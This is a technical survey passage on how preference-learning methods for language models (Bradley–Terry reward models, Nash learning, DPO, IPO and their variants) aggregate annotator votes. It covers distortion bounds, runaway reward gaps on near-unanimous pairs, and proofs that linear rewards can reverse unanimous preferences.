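Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight in the loss to responses that have many similar ones. If b and c together had the same weight as a, b's lead would narrow, but its weighted Borda score would still be higher, at 0.575 to a's 0.55. The remedy's guarantee assumes that people barely distinguish between similar responses, but here all five people prefer b to c.

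### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single reward with a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. It then sets two policies against each other, each optimized to produce the response that more people prefer. At equilibrium, no other policy wins more than half of the comparisons against the trained one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies this equilibrium with maximal lotteries. This voting rule, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, chooses a probability distribution over the candidates.

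If there is a Condorcet winner, a policy that always gives it beats every other policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium policy is therefore unique and always gives the Condorcet winner. In the five-annotator example, that response is a. The classical three-way cycle has no Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy gives each response with probability one third.

Copies of a candidate do not distort maximal lotteries as they do Borda count. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), duplicating one candidate leaves the probabilities of unrelated candidates unchanged, and a lottery that is maximal for each of two groups is also maximal for the two combined. However, Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original.

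Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because its policy mixes several responses when no Condorcet winner exists. When one exists, the policy always gives that response, which makes it as one-sided as a fully optimized RLHF policy. In the five-annotator example, two of the annotators would get their last choice every time. Developers who want to keep a single reward can instead fit it to majority labels, which also ranks the Condorcet winner first.

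### How much average value each rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the rules by the average value that annotators get from the chosen response. Their main assumptions are:

- Each annotator assigns every response a value u between 0 and 1.
- An annotator prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η > 0 is the same for everyone and measures how reliably differences in value determine choices.
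- The data come from annotators drawn independently from the population. The two responses in each comparison are also independent draws, from a fixed distribution that gives every response some chance.
- The number of annotators grows without limit.

Gölz and colleagues define a rule's distortion as the highest possible average value divided by the average value the rule achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the highest possible average.

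The argument for Condorcet winners takes a few lines. Let U(x) be the average value of x, and let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, where it is steepest. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η be its average slope between 0 and η. Because σ flattens as it moves away from zero,

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)).

Let x be a Condorcet winner and y the response with the highest average value. If they differ, the left side is positive, so U(y)/U(x) is less than L/ℓ. The same reasoning applies to the mixed policies of Nash learning, because they win at least half the time against any single response.

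A Borda winner may lose its direct comparison with the best response. It is only guaranteed to do at least as well as that response on average against the comparison set. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to use inequalities of this kind twice, and they get a bound of (L/ℓ)².

In the paper's example, an annotator who values one response at 1 and another at 0 still chooses the worse one 1% of the time, so η is about 4.60 and L/ℓ is about 2.34.

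| Rule | Distortion at η ≈ 4.60 | Distortion for large η |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | about η/2 |
| Borda winner | between 3.15 and 5.50 | between about η and η²/4 |

No rule can guarantee less than 2.34 if each annotator provides only one comparison, because a few people with a strong preference can be exactly offset by many people with a slight one. The strong preference adds more to average value, but σ flattens, so it does not produce proportionally more wins. In such a population every pair can split evenly, and the comparisons then give no information about which response is best.

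These figures favor Nash learning, but they are worst cases and do not show that a Condorcet winner is better in any particular population. In the first of the two sets of values above, b is far better than a. Nash learning's advantage also depends on η. At η = 1, where people often choose the response they value less, the bounds are 1.08 for Nash learning and 1.17 for Borda, so the choice of method hardly matters.

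At the other extreme, where every annotator always follows a fixed ranking, as in the five-annotator example, Gölz and colleagues note that Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. Their finite bounds rely on people choosing less consistently when they care less. If people are inconsistent because of haste or confusion instead, their inconsistency is weak evidence of how strong their preferences are, and the bounds are no longer justified.

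All the bounds so far apply to a policy that can move freely away from the reference policy. When it must stay close, Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before. In their construction, as in the five-annotator example, a third response decides the order of the other two. Nearly everyone slightly prefers a to b and much prefers c to both, but a tiny minority strongly prefers b. Almost all the comparisons involve c, and because of the minority's votes, b does slightly better against c than a does. The fit therefore ranks b above a, although a wins their direct comparison. The ranking matters because the reference policy almost never produces c, the response most people want, so training can only shift probability between a and b, and it shifts it to b.

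In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the reference policy produces. They find that when the compared responses come from the reference policy, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards grows only in proportion to η, which is within a constant factor of the best any rule can guarantee.

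## The weight of near-unanimous comparisons

In the five-annotator example, b loses to a but gets the higher reward because everyone prefers b to c, while only three of the five prefer a to c. Whether the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives such lopsided comparisons too much weight depends on what "weight" means. A unanimous pair can lower the loss far more than a contested one, but its influence on the ranking is much more limited.

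### How much one pair can lower the loss

Consider a single pair, with P the share of annotators who prefer a to b and d = r(a) − r(b). The average loss per comparison is

P log(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − P) log(1 + e^d).

At d = 0 this equals log 2, or about 0.693, whatever P is. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, state that when P is strictly between 0 and 1 the only minimum is at the log-odds, d = log(P/(1 − P)). Substituting this value shows that the pair can lower the loss by at most

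log 2 + P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P).

| Share preferring a | Largest reduction in loss | Best reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 4.60 |
| 100% | 0.693 | infinite |

A unanimous pair can lower the loss about 34 times as much as a 60:40 pair and about 3,500 times as much as a 51:49 pair. A majority count would treat each of the three as one win. Near an even split, the reduction in loss is roughly 2(P − 1/2)², so halving a narrow majority's lead cuts the reduction to about a quarter.

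These figures describe each pair in isolation. When several pairs share responses, they can't all have their best reward gaps, and the fitted rewards depend on how strongly the loss penalizes each pair for departing from its best gap.

### How hard one pair can pull

The slope of the average loss with respect to d is σ(d) − P. Widening the gap therefore lowers the loss as long as P exceeds σ(d), and the residual P − σ(d) is the rate at which the loss falls. The residual cannot exceed 1, and for a unanimous pair it shrinks toward 0 as σ(d) approaches 1. At equal rewards it is 0.5 for a unanimous pair and 0.1 for a 60:40 pair, a ratio of 5 rather than 34.

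With complete data and free scores, each response's predicted wins equal its recorded wins at the optimum, and the ranking depends only on total raw win shares. Raising b's share against c from 90% to 100% adds as much to b's total as raising it from 50% to 60%, although the log-odds change far more in the first case.

In the five-annotator example, the unanimous pair ends up pulling no harder than the other two pairs. The model underestimates a's share against b, b's against c and c's against a by 17.6 percentage points each, so the two pulls on each response cancel.

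This limit depends on being able to set each response's score freely. With a linear reward, a unanimous pair can even get too little weight if its two responses have nearly identical features.

### The 80% threshold

A lopsided vote between b and c can still rank b above a, even when a wins 60% of the vote against each. If q is the share who prefer b to c, a's win shares add up to 1.2 and b's to 0.4 + q, so b overtakes a only when q is above 80%.

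With five annotators, we can lower q by having members of the first group switch from a ≻ b ≻ c to a ≻ c ≻ b.

| Annotators who prefer b to c | Wins of a, b and c | r(a) − r(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6, 7, 2 | −0.31 |

Nobody changes their mind about a in any of these cases, and the majorities always form the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c. The order of a and b still changes because of votes that do not involve a.

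Social choice theorists call the opposite property independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters compare those two. An and colleagues note that Borda-like rules violate it, but so do the majority-based rules of Copeland and Kemeny, so the violation alone is a weak argument against Bradley–Terry. The more specific complaint is that the size of the majority for b over c affects the result here, while a majority count would use only its direction.

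### Log-odds and the tie to the reference policy

Near-unanimity affects the size of reward gaps much more than their order. For an isolated pair, the best-fitting gap is 2.2 when 90% agree, 4.6 when 99% agree and 6.9 when 99.9% agree, and it grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. In the five-annotator example, comparisons with response a limit the gap between b and c to 1.55. But if a dataset contains only one pair of responses to a prompt, no other comparison of those responses limits the gap.

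Because the log-odds are so steep near 0 and 1, small errors there can also change predictions about other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers a model that has learned that k beats j 2% of the time. If the model has also learned that i beats k 98.01% of the time, it predicts that i has a 50% chance of beating j. If it has learned 99.99% instead, the paper's formula gives i a 99.5% chance (the paper prints 0.96). Xu and Kankanhalli also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, with one pair fixed at 99:1. Small changes in the votes on a second pair sometimes reversed the model's preference on a third pair that was not in the data. Some of the jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases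 and difficulties in optimization interfered.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the divergence lets DPO overpower its tie to the reference policy. The gap in DPO's implicit reward is β times the change in the log-odds of producing a rather than b. For an isolated pair, setting this gap equal to the log-odds of the vote gives

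π(a)/π(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × (P/(1 − P))^(1/β).

A large β normally keeps the policy close to the reference. With β = 10, a 60% vote multiplies the odds of a over b by 1.04, and a 99% vote multiplies them by 1.58. A unanimous vote multiplies the odds by infinity for any β, so the trained policy never produces b.

This may be acceptable if everyone really does prefer a. It is harder to defend when the vote only looks unanimous because there are few labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues imagine a pair on which 80% of people prefer a. A single label always looks unanimous, and one time in five it favors the less popular option. Three independent labels all agree 52% of the time, five labels 33% and ten labels 11%. Having few labels per comparison is common even in data collected to study disagreement. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025)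 had three to five annotators per comparison.

RLHF with a separate reward model may be less affected. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that developers usually regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy still has some effect. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this regularization. Stopping DPO training early would help, but then the stopping time, rather than β, would determine how far the policy moves.

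They tested the argument on three artificial responses, with one comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO converged to always producing a at every strength of regularization they tried. DPO also pushes the probability of a response toward zero if the response has lost its only comparison. They expect this to be a problem when there are many possible responses and few labels, because such responses are then common.

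Another of the paper's experiments is less convincing. One of its four responses beats each of the others with 75% of the vote, but DPO favored a response that won 99% against one opponent and only 25% against the other two. The paper attributes this to the 99% result. But summed over the three opponents, the win shares are 2.25 for the first response and 1.49 for the second. With evenly sampled comparisons, DPO's optimum would favor the first, so the reported choice must come from the particular sample or the training run.

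### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a family of objectives, one for each non-decreasing function Ψ. Each objective rewards a response y with the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over its opponents y′, and subtracts the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model is true, the best policy is the same as DPO's.

When the Bradley–Terry model is false, averaging log-odds can give lopsided votes much more influence than DPO does. Suppose a beats each of three other responses with 70% of the vote. One of them, b, wins 40% against d and 99.9% against c. The log-odds add up to 2.5 for a and 5.7 for b, so averaging them ranks b first. The win shares add up to 2.1 for a and 1.7 for b, so a Bradley–Terry fit to complete data ranks a first. An isolated pair can override the reference policy because log-odds are unbounded,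 but DPO doesn't rank several responses by their average log-odds.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(P) = P. It rewards a response with its average win share s(y), which lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β).

IPO can therefore multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β), whatever the vote. Since the reward is the win share itself, b still gets the higher reward in the five-annotator example. IPO limits how far the policy moves but does not give priority to the majority's choice.

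In training, IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference policy. Each comparison contributes

(h − 1/(2β))².

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that this loss is equivalent to the win-share objective for any sampling distribution that includes every response. The distribution still matters because it determines which opponents IPO averages over.

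The average squared loss on an isolated pair is lowest when the log-odds of a over b have risen by (2P − 1)/(2β), where P is the share of labels that favor a. A unanimous pair shifts the log-odds five times as far as a 60:40 pair, and the shift is always finite. If a and b start out equally likely, a unanimous vote raises the probability of a to 62% with β = 1 and to 99.3% with β = 0.1. DPO would raise it to 100% in both cases.

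*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that when each pair has only one label, IPO gives every pair the same target, so training exaggerates weak preferences and holds back strong ones. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C-3DPO* that IPO then in effect treats each recorded choice as a 62:38 vote. They attribute IPO's protection to these softened labels rather than to the squared loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) keeps the logistic loss but treats each choice as a vote of 1 − ε to ε, which also makes the best gap finite.

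### Later tests and remedies

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tested the predicted divergence on real language models by tracking the log-odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one. After 2,000 training steps with β = 0.1, the log-odds had reached 1,540 under DPO but fluctuated around the predicted value of 5 under IPO. On six more models, they reached between 204 and 629 under DPO and again stayed near 5 under IPO. On other datasets, IPO's values matched the prediction less closely, ranging from about 0 to 8.5, but remained far below DPO's.

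Deliberately flipping some labels also had the predicted effect. DPO's final value fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114 with 5% flipped and 64 with 20% flipped. The formula for an isolated pair gives about 29 and 14, so Xu and colleagues needed a fitted constant to match the observed values. This is good evidence that apparent unanimity causes the runaway growth, since a little disagreement prevents most of it.

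IPO and cDPO, which prevent that growth, did not improve on DPO in IFEval, a benchmark that scores instruction-following without a judge model. IPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points below DPO on three models, and cDPO scored 0.8 to 1.3 points below. Adding smoothing like cDPO's to SimPO, a method with no reference policy, raised its scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points. IFEval doesn't measure whether a model respects the balance of opinion among annotators, so these scores provide little evidence about whether DPO gives near-unanimous votes too much influence.

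Another remedy is to train on vote shares as soft labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) computes them from individual votes, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the DPO loss weights the two possible outcomes of a comparison by q and 1 − q, where q is the probability that people prefer the response marked as chosen. This helps if the alternative is to discard minority votes. If all the votes are already in the dataset, it doesn't change a pair's average loss, because a soft label of 0.6 is equivalent to three votes against two. A pair with a single label still has q = 1.

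Adding one imaginary vote to each side would deal with that case. A single label would then count as a 67% vote, five unanimous labels as 86% and a hundred as 99%, so the reward gap would grow with the evidence. With complete data, the added votes move every win share toward one half by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, which assumes that the true vote share may differ from the recorded share q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the degree of caution, and trains against the least favorable share in that range. With ρ = 0.1, an isolated 60:40 pair produces no reward gap, and a 99:1 pair produces a gap of 3.1 instead of 4.6. But q(1 − q) is zero for a unanimous pair, so its gap remains infinite unless the developer also smooths the labels. DPO-PRO therefore guards against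 overconfidence on contested pairs but increases the imbalance between contested and unanimous pairs.

Even finite gaps can move a policy that needs no correction. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that if DPO, IPO or a similar loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it must worsen the policy on prompts where the reference was already ideal. Suppose the ideal is to match the annotators' split, and that both the annotators and the reference policy favor a over b by 60 to 40. With β = 1, DPO raises the probability of a to 69% and IPO raises it to 62%, because both losses use the vote to shift the policy away from the reference, even when the reference already matches the vote.

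## How a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

When every response has its own score and the data are complete, the Bradley–Terry fit scores one response above another whenever all annotators prefer the first. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can fail when the reward is linear, r(y) = θ·φ(y). They constructed a case in which the best-fitting linear reward reverses a unanimous preference.

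### The theorem

The result covers many losses besides Bradley–Terry. Suppose each comparison adds ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) to the total, so that ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t) gives the Bradley–Terry loss. Ge and colleagues assume that:

- ℓ(t) is lower than ℓ(0) for some t;
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

Setting θ = 0 ties all the responses, and the first condition excludes losses for which this is always optimal. Convexity means the slope of ℓ never falls as t increases, and strict convexity means it always rises. The Bradley–Terry loss meets both versions of the second condition. The strictly convex version also allows losses that penalize the winner for leading by too much.

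Under these conditions, any rule that minimizes the total loss over linear rewards fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. This means that violations occur for some sets of responses and annotators, but not necessarily for all of them.

Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator ranks all the responses, so the failure does not come from some annotators judging more responses than others. They also assume that each annotator's ranking follows from a linear reward with that annotator's own parameter vector. Using any one of these vectors as θ would respect every unanimous preference, so a suitable linear reward always exists, but minimizing the loss can produce one that violates a unanimous preference.

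A loss may approach its lower limit only as θ grows without bound, in which case no best θ exists. Ge and colleagues therefore define the rule by the ranking it returns, and allow a ranking only if the parameter vectors that produce it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to that limit. In their construction, every θ that respects the unanimous preference keeps the loss at least a fixed amount above the limit, so no way of breaking ties would make the rule respect that preference.

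### The proof

The construction starts with three responses whose features are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A share p > 1/2 of the annotators ranks them a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rest rank them in reverse, c ≻ b ≻ a.

Since these three points do not lie on a line, we can fit free scores first and then find the θ that yields them. Since r(c) = 0, the conversion is

θ₁ = r(a) − r(b), θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a).

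Fitting the Bradley–Terry loss with p = 2/3 gives r(a) ≈ 0.94 and r(b) ≈ 0.47, so θ ≈ (0.47, 0). The reward for b is exactly halfway between the rewards for a and c because all three pairs split in the same proportion. Since the loss is convex, the combined loss from the pairs (a, b) and (b, c) with r(a) held fixed is lowest when the two reward gaps are equal.

Other losses may have several optimal parameter vectors. Ge and colleagues show that p can be chosen so that they all have θ₁ above some positive number A and θ₂ below some number B. They also choose p to be rational, so that a finite group of annotators can split in exactly that proportion.

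Next, each response gets a near-copy:

- a′ = (2 − ε, 1)
- b′ = (1 − ε, 1)
- c′ = (−ε, δε)

Here ε and δ are small positive numbers. The larger camp ranks a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the smaller camp ranks c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. Both camps prefer c′ to c, and they disagree on the other fourteen pairs.

If ε were zero, each copy would coincide with its original. Every comparison between two original responses would then appear four times, because each could be the original or the copy. Comparing a response with its own copy would add a constant to the loss, since their rewards would be equal for any θ. The total loss would be four times the original loss plus 3ℓ(0), so the same θ would be optimal.

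The reward of c′ is ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂), and the reward of c is zero. If δ is small enough that δB < A, the expression in parentheses is negative at every optimal θ, so c′ has a lower reward than c. The sign of this expression does not depend on ε, so making the copies more similar to the originals shrinks the reward gap but never reverses it.

At ε = 0, c′ and c are the same point, so the argument must be extended to small positive ε. At θ = 0, the total loss over the fifteen pairs is 15ℓ(0). A parameter vector that puts a very large gap between a and b, or between b and c, has a higher loss, because some annotators disagree with the gap whichever way it points. The best θ therefore stays inside a fixed bounded region however small ε is. Within that region, a small change in ε changes the loss only slightly, so by Berge's maximum theorem the optimal vectors for small ε stay close to optimal vectors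 for ε = 0. For small enough ε, they all still make −θ₁ + δθ₂ negative, so the fit ranks c above c′, although every annotator prefers c′.

The same case violates pairwise majority consistency. More than half of the annotators share a ranking that a linear reward can express, but the fitted reward produces a different one.

A strictly convex loss might also be lower when the rejected response leads slightly than when the two responses tie. In that case, the reversal doesn't require copies. With one annotator and two responses at (1, 0) and (0, 1), minimizing the loss ranks the rejected response first.

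### A slip in the published proof

The published proof gives the larger camp the parameter vector (1, 1) and lists the resulting reward of c′ as (1 − δ)ε. The correct value is −ε + δε = −(1 − δ)ε, which is negative because δ < 1 in the proof. An annotator with this vector would prefer c to c′, so the preference that the fit reverses would not be unanimous.

Replacing (1, 1) with (1, t), where t > 1/δ, repairs the proof. The rewards of a, a′, b, b′, c′ and c become 2 + t, 2 + t − ε, 1 + t, 1 + t − ε, (tδ − 1)ε and 0, in the intended order. Nothing else has to change, because the loss depends on the annotators only through their rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the proof contains an incorrect value of θ and that correcting it establishes the theorem.

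In retelling the construction, Hollender and Kraiczy keep the vector (1, 1) but require only that c′ lie to the left of c, at a point both camps prefer. This also works for the Bradley–Terry loss. When all three responses have close copies, the fitted θ has almost no second component, so c′ can move up by more than it moves left, for instance to (−ε, 2ε). An annotator with vector (1, 1) then prefers c′ to c, but the fit still ranks c′ below c.

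### Three annotators and four responses

Hollender and Kraiczy note that four responses are enough to reverse a unanimous preference, because only one needs a copy. Three responses are too few. If the three do not lie on a line, the linear reward behaves like a free-score reward and respects unanimity. If they do, annotators with linear rewards who agree on one pair agree on every pair, so the fit has no disagreement to resolve badly.

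As a numerical example, let a, b and c be as before and c′ = (−0.01, 0.005). Two annotators have the vector (1, 3) and rank a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c. The third has the vector (−1, 0) and ranks c′ ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a, so all three prefer c′ to c. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over linear rewards gives θ ≈ (0.337, 0.195).

| Response | Reward for the first two annotators | Reward for the third | Fitted linear reward | Fitted free score, with c at 0 |
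|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | −2 | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| b | 4 | −1 | 0.53 | 1.14 |
| c′ | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.0024 | 1.14 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear fit ranks c′ last. When scores are fitted to the same eighteen comparisons without the linear restriction, c′ ranks well above c. These scores must follow the Borda ranking, and c′ has five wins to c's two. Both fits use the same data and loss, so the restriction to linear rewards must cause the difference.

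The linear reward also violates pairwise majority consistency. The majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the first two annotators' vector would produce it, but the fitted reward ranks them a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ c′.

Reversing the unanimous preference lowers the total loss by only about 0.1%, from 11.725 at the best θ that ties c′ with c to 11.712 at the fitted θ.

Moving c′ farther away in the same direction removes the reversal. With c′ = (−0.1, 0.05), the annotators' rankings stay the same, but the fit becomes θ ≈ (0.165, 0.479) and gives c′ a reward of about 0.007. The learned order changes at about c′ = (−0.079, 0.040).

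### Where the fit puts b

Because the reward is linear, the gap between c′ and c depends on the rewards of a and b. Substituting the formulas for θ₁ and θ₂ gives

r(c′) = 0.02 r(b) − 0.015 r(a).

If r(a) is positive, c′ scores above c only when b is more than three quarters of the way up from c to a. The first two annotators place b at four fifths, so they prefer c′. The third annotator places b only halfway, but their reward for a is negative, which reverses the inequality, so they prefer c′ as well.

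The fit ranks a, b and c in the majority's order, but it does not place b where the majority does. The recorded comparisons contain only the annotators' choices, so they do not show that two annotators consider b nearly as good as a. If c′ coincided with c, the best fit would place b 59% of the way up. Because c′ is slightly separate from c, the actual fit places b at 61%, still well short of the 75% needed. When c′ moves to (−0.1, 0.05), b rises to 80% and the order is correct.

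### Disagreement limits the size of θ

With free scores, the residual P − σ(d) measures how strongly a pair pulls on the gap between its two rewards. With a linear reward, the pair pulls on θ instead, with a strength equal to the residual times the length of the difference vector (one response's features minus the other's).

In the three-annotator example, the residual for c′ and c is about 0.50, since everyone prefers c′ and the model predicts almost an even split. The residual for a and b is only 0.083, but their difference vector has length 1, compared with 0.011 for c′ and c. The unanimous pair therefore contributes about one fifteenth as much to the gradient for θ as the disputed pair.

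More comparisons can make up for a short difference vector. Counting each annotator's comparison of c′ with c nine times restores the right order, but counting it eight times is not quite enough. This is close to the effect of making the difference vector eight times longer.

A larger θ would also reduce the loss on the unanimous pair by widening c′'s lead over c. If θ were 600 times the first two annotators' vector, c′ would lead c by 3, and its predicted chance of beating c would be 95%. But a would then lead c by 3,000, and the third annotator's preference for c over a would alone add about 3,000 to the loss.

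Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as an implicit limit on the length of θ. When the disputed difference vectors span the feature space, θ cannot grow far in any direction without creating a large reward gap on some disputed pair, which raises the loss. If they all lay along one line, θ could grow at right angles to it without raising the loss on those pairs. The learned reward would then agree with even a unanimous preference whose difference vector is short, provided that vector did not lie on the same line.

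Halpern and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a comparison's loss falls when the preferred response's reward overtakes the other's, and keeps falling as the gap widens. If each response has its own freely chosen score, widening the gap on one pair need not affect an unrelated pair. In a linear reward, every pair depends on the same parameters θ, so a change that widens one gap can reverse the order of another pair. The loss may fall further when θ widens the gaps on frequent comparisons between responses with distant feature vectors than when it corrects the order of two responses whose feature vectors are close.

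Neither explanation requires the reward to be exactly linear, and the failure also occurs in some larger reward classes. Whether it occurs depends on which comparisons the data contain, and under idealized conditions evenly spread comparisons prevent it. Replacing the vote shares with majority verdicts does not prevent the failure, since Ge and colleagues prove that every rule for linear rewards that uses only those verdicts also fails Pareto optimality.

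### One annotator and an explicit limit

Hollender and Kraiczy show the same mechanism with a single annotator by limiting the length of θ directly. In a numerical version of their example, the annotator's vector is (0.5, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so ranks a ≻ c ≻ b.

If the size of θ is not limited, training can recover this ranking, because multiplying the annotator's vector by larger and larger numbers brings the loss on all three comparisons toward zero. Any θ that scores b at least as high as c has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, on that pair.

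If θ must have length 1, the best θ is about (1.00, 0.004), which gives c a reward of −0.01 and ranks it below b. The two comparisons involving a both favor a large first component, and their difference vectors have length about 1. The comparison of c with b favors a larger second component, but its difference vector has length only 0.014. The fit would rank c above b only if the limit on θ's length rose to about 7.5.

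The example has only one annotator, so it isolates the effect of limiting θ from any effect of disagreement. Regularizing free scores with a penalty on large rewards preserves the unanimity guarantee, but limiting the parameters of a linear reward can make the fitted reward reverse the annotator's preference.

### Near-identical responses

One objection is that the reversal is so small that it hardly matters. The proof relies on c′ being very close to c, and in the three-annotator example their rewards differ by 0.0024. Moving c′ farther along the same line never widens the reversed gap beyond about 0.005. With the example's gap of 0.0024, reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 would lower the odds of c′ over c by only about 2%. The weight would have to be about 0.001 for the odds to change tenfold.

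Halpern and colleagues give another reason to care less about such pairs. Annotators may slightly prefer one wording of an answer to another, but such preferences usually do not reflect the quality a reward model should capture.

However, two responses can have similar features and still differ in an important way. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two nearly identical solutions to a coding problem, one correct and one with a logical error that makes it wrong. The paper shows that the size of a pair's Bradley–Terry update to a reward model's final scoring layer is the prediction error on that pair multiplied by the distance between the two responses' representations. For the rest of the network, it derives an upper bound of the same form under a smoothness assumption.

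They then measured updates on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with more distant representations produced larger updates. Reasoning pairs had the closest representations on average and the smallest updates, even though a small difference in reasoning can decide whether an answer is right.

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which weights each pair in inverse proportion to the distance between its two representations. They tested it with two base models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs each, and it improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some cases. This is good evidence that the ordinary loss undertrains some pairs that matter, but weaker evidence about unanimity, because the experiments did not compare annotators with one another. They also trained the representations,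 so the distances could change, whereas the theorem keeps them fixed.

Weighting by distance can also overcorrect. In the three-annotator example, it puts c′ above c by about 0.04 but puts b above a by about 2, although two of the three annotators prefer a. The pair c′ and c gets about 90 times the weight of the pair a and b, so the fit widens the gap between two almost identical responses and reverses a majority preference.

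A stronger reply to the objection is that a reward model also scores responses outside the training data. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that an annotator with a linear reward who prefers a move in one direction also prefers any longer move in that direction. Suppose the trained reward model scores a new response located at (−1, 0.5), a hundred times as far from c as c′ is. The first two annotators value it at 0.5 and the third at 1, so all three clearly prefer it to c, but the fitted reward gives it −0.24. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of c over the new response by about 11.

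The fit can reverse a unanimous preference only if the two options have similar features in the training data. The mistake can still be large in use, when the learned reward compares options that differ in the same direction but by much more. Including that larger comparison in the training data would have corrected the mistake.

### Unanimity among people and principles

The second objection, which Hollender and Kraiczy accept, is that large groups are almost never unanimous. If each person independently preferred c′ with probability 0.95, a group of five would be unanimous 77% of the time, but a group of a hundred only 0.6% of the time.

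The failure can also occur without perfect agreement. Suppose the three annotators are replaced by 3,000 people in the same proportions, and thirty of them switch to preferring c to c′. The comparison of c′ with c then has slightly less influence on θ than before, so the fit still ranks c first, against the preference of 99% of the annotators. Overriding so large a majority would be hard to defend for most of the same reasons as a Pareto violation.

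The number of annotators can also be small, because a few written principles can take their place. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a developer's written principles guide the comparisons. Ge and colleagues' construction needs only two principles with unequal weight. Hollender and Kraiczy write that, in this setting, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

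The three-annotator example can be read this way. Let the first two annotators both stand for helpfulness, so that it counts twice, and let the third stand for harmlessness. The rewards in the table are then the responses' scores on the two principles. Written in terms of these scores, the fitted reward is approximately

0.065 × helpfulness − 0.27 × harmlessness.

The fit gives harmlessness a negative weight, even though one of the three annotators cares only about harmlessness. In every disputed comparison, the more helpful response is also less harmless, so low harmlessness helps predict which response wins the vote. Helpfulness alone would place b four fifths of the way from c to a, which is too high to fit the disputed comparisons well. Harmlessness places b halfway between them, and subtracting it moves b down toward that midpoint. Ordinary regression can produce similar sign reversals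 when two predictors are strongly correlated. Because of the negative weight, a response that scores one point lower than c on both principles gets a reward about 0.2 higher than c's.

This reading assumes that each principle corresponds to a fixed direction in the feature space. Hollender and Kraiczy base the assumption on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which language models learn to represent some high-level concepts approximately linearly. They call the assumption a simplification but find it more realistic for a few principles than for many people. It is least plausible for principles whose meaning depends on context, since a detail that makes one answer more helpful may make another less helpful.

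A developer who had reliable numerical scores for each principle could avoid the problem by adding them with positive weights, because a response that was better on every principle would always get a higher total. Pairwise judgments show only which response each principle favors, so the Bradley–Terry fit has to estimate the weights from the pattern of wins.

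## Larger reward models

A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference because a few shared parameters determine all its scores. A reward with more parameters can adjust its scores more independently, but whether a large enough reward model respects unanimity depends on how many responses it has to score.

### When a linear reward is flexible enough

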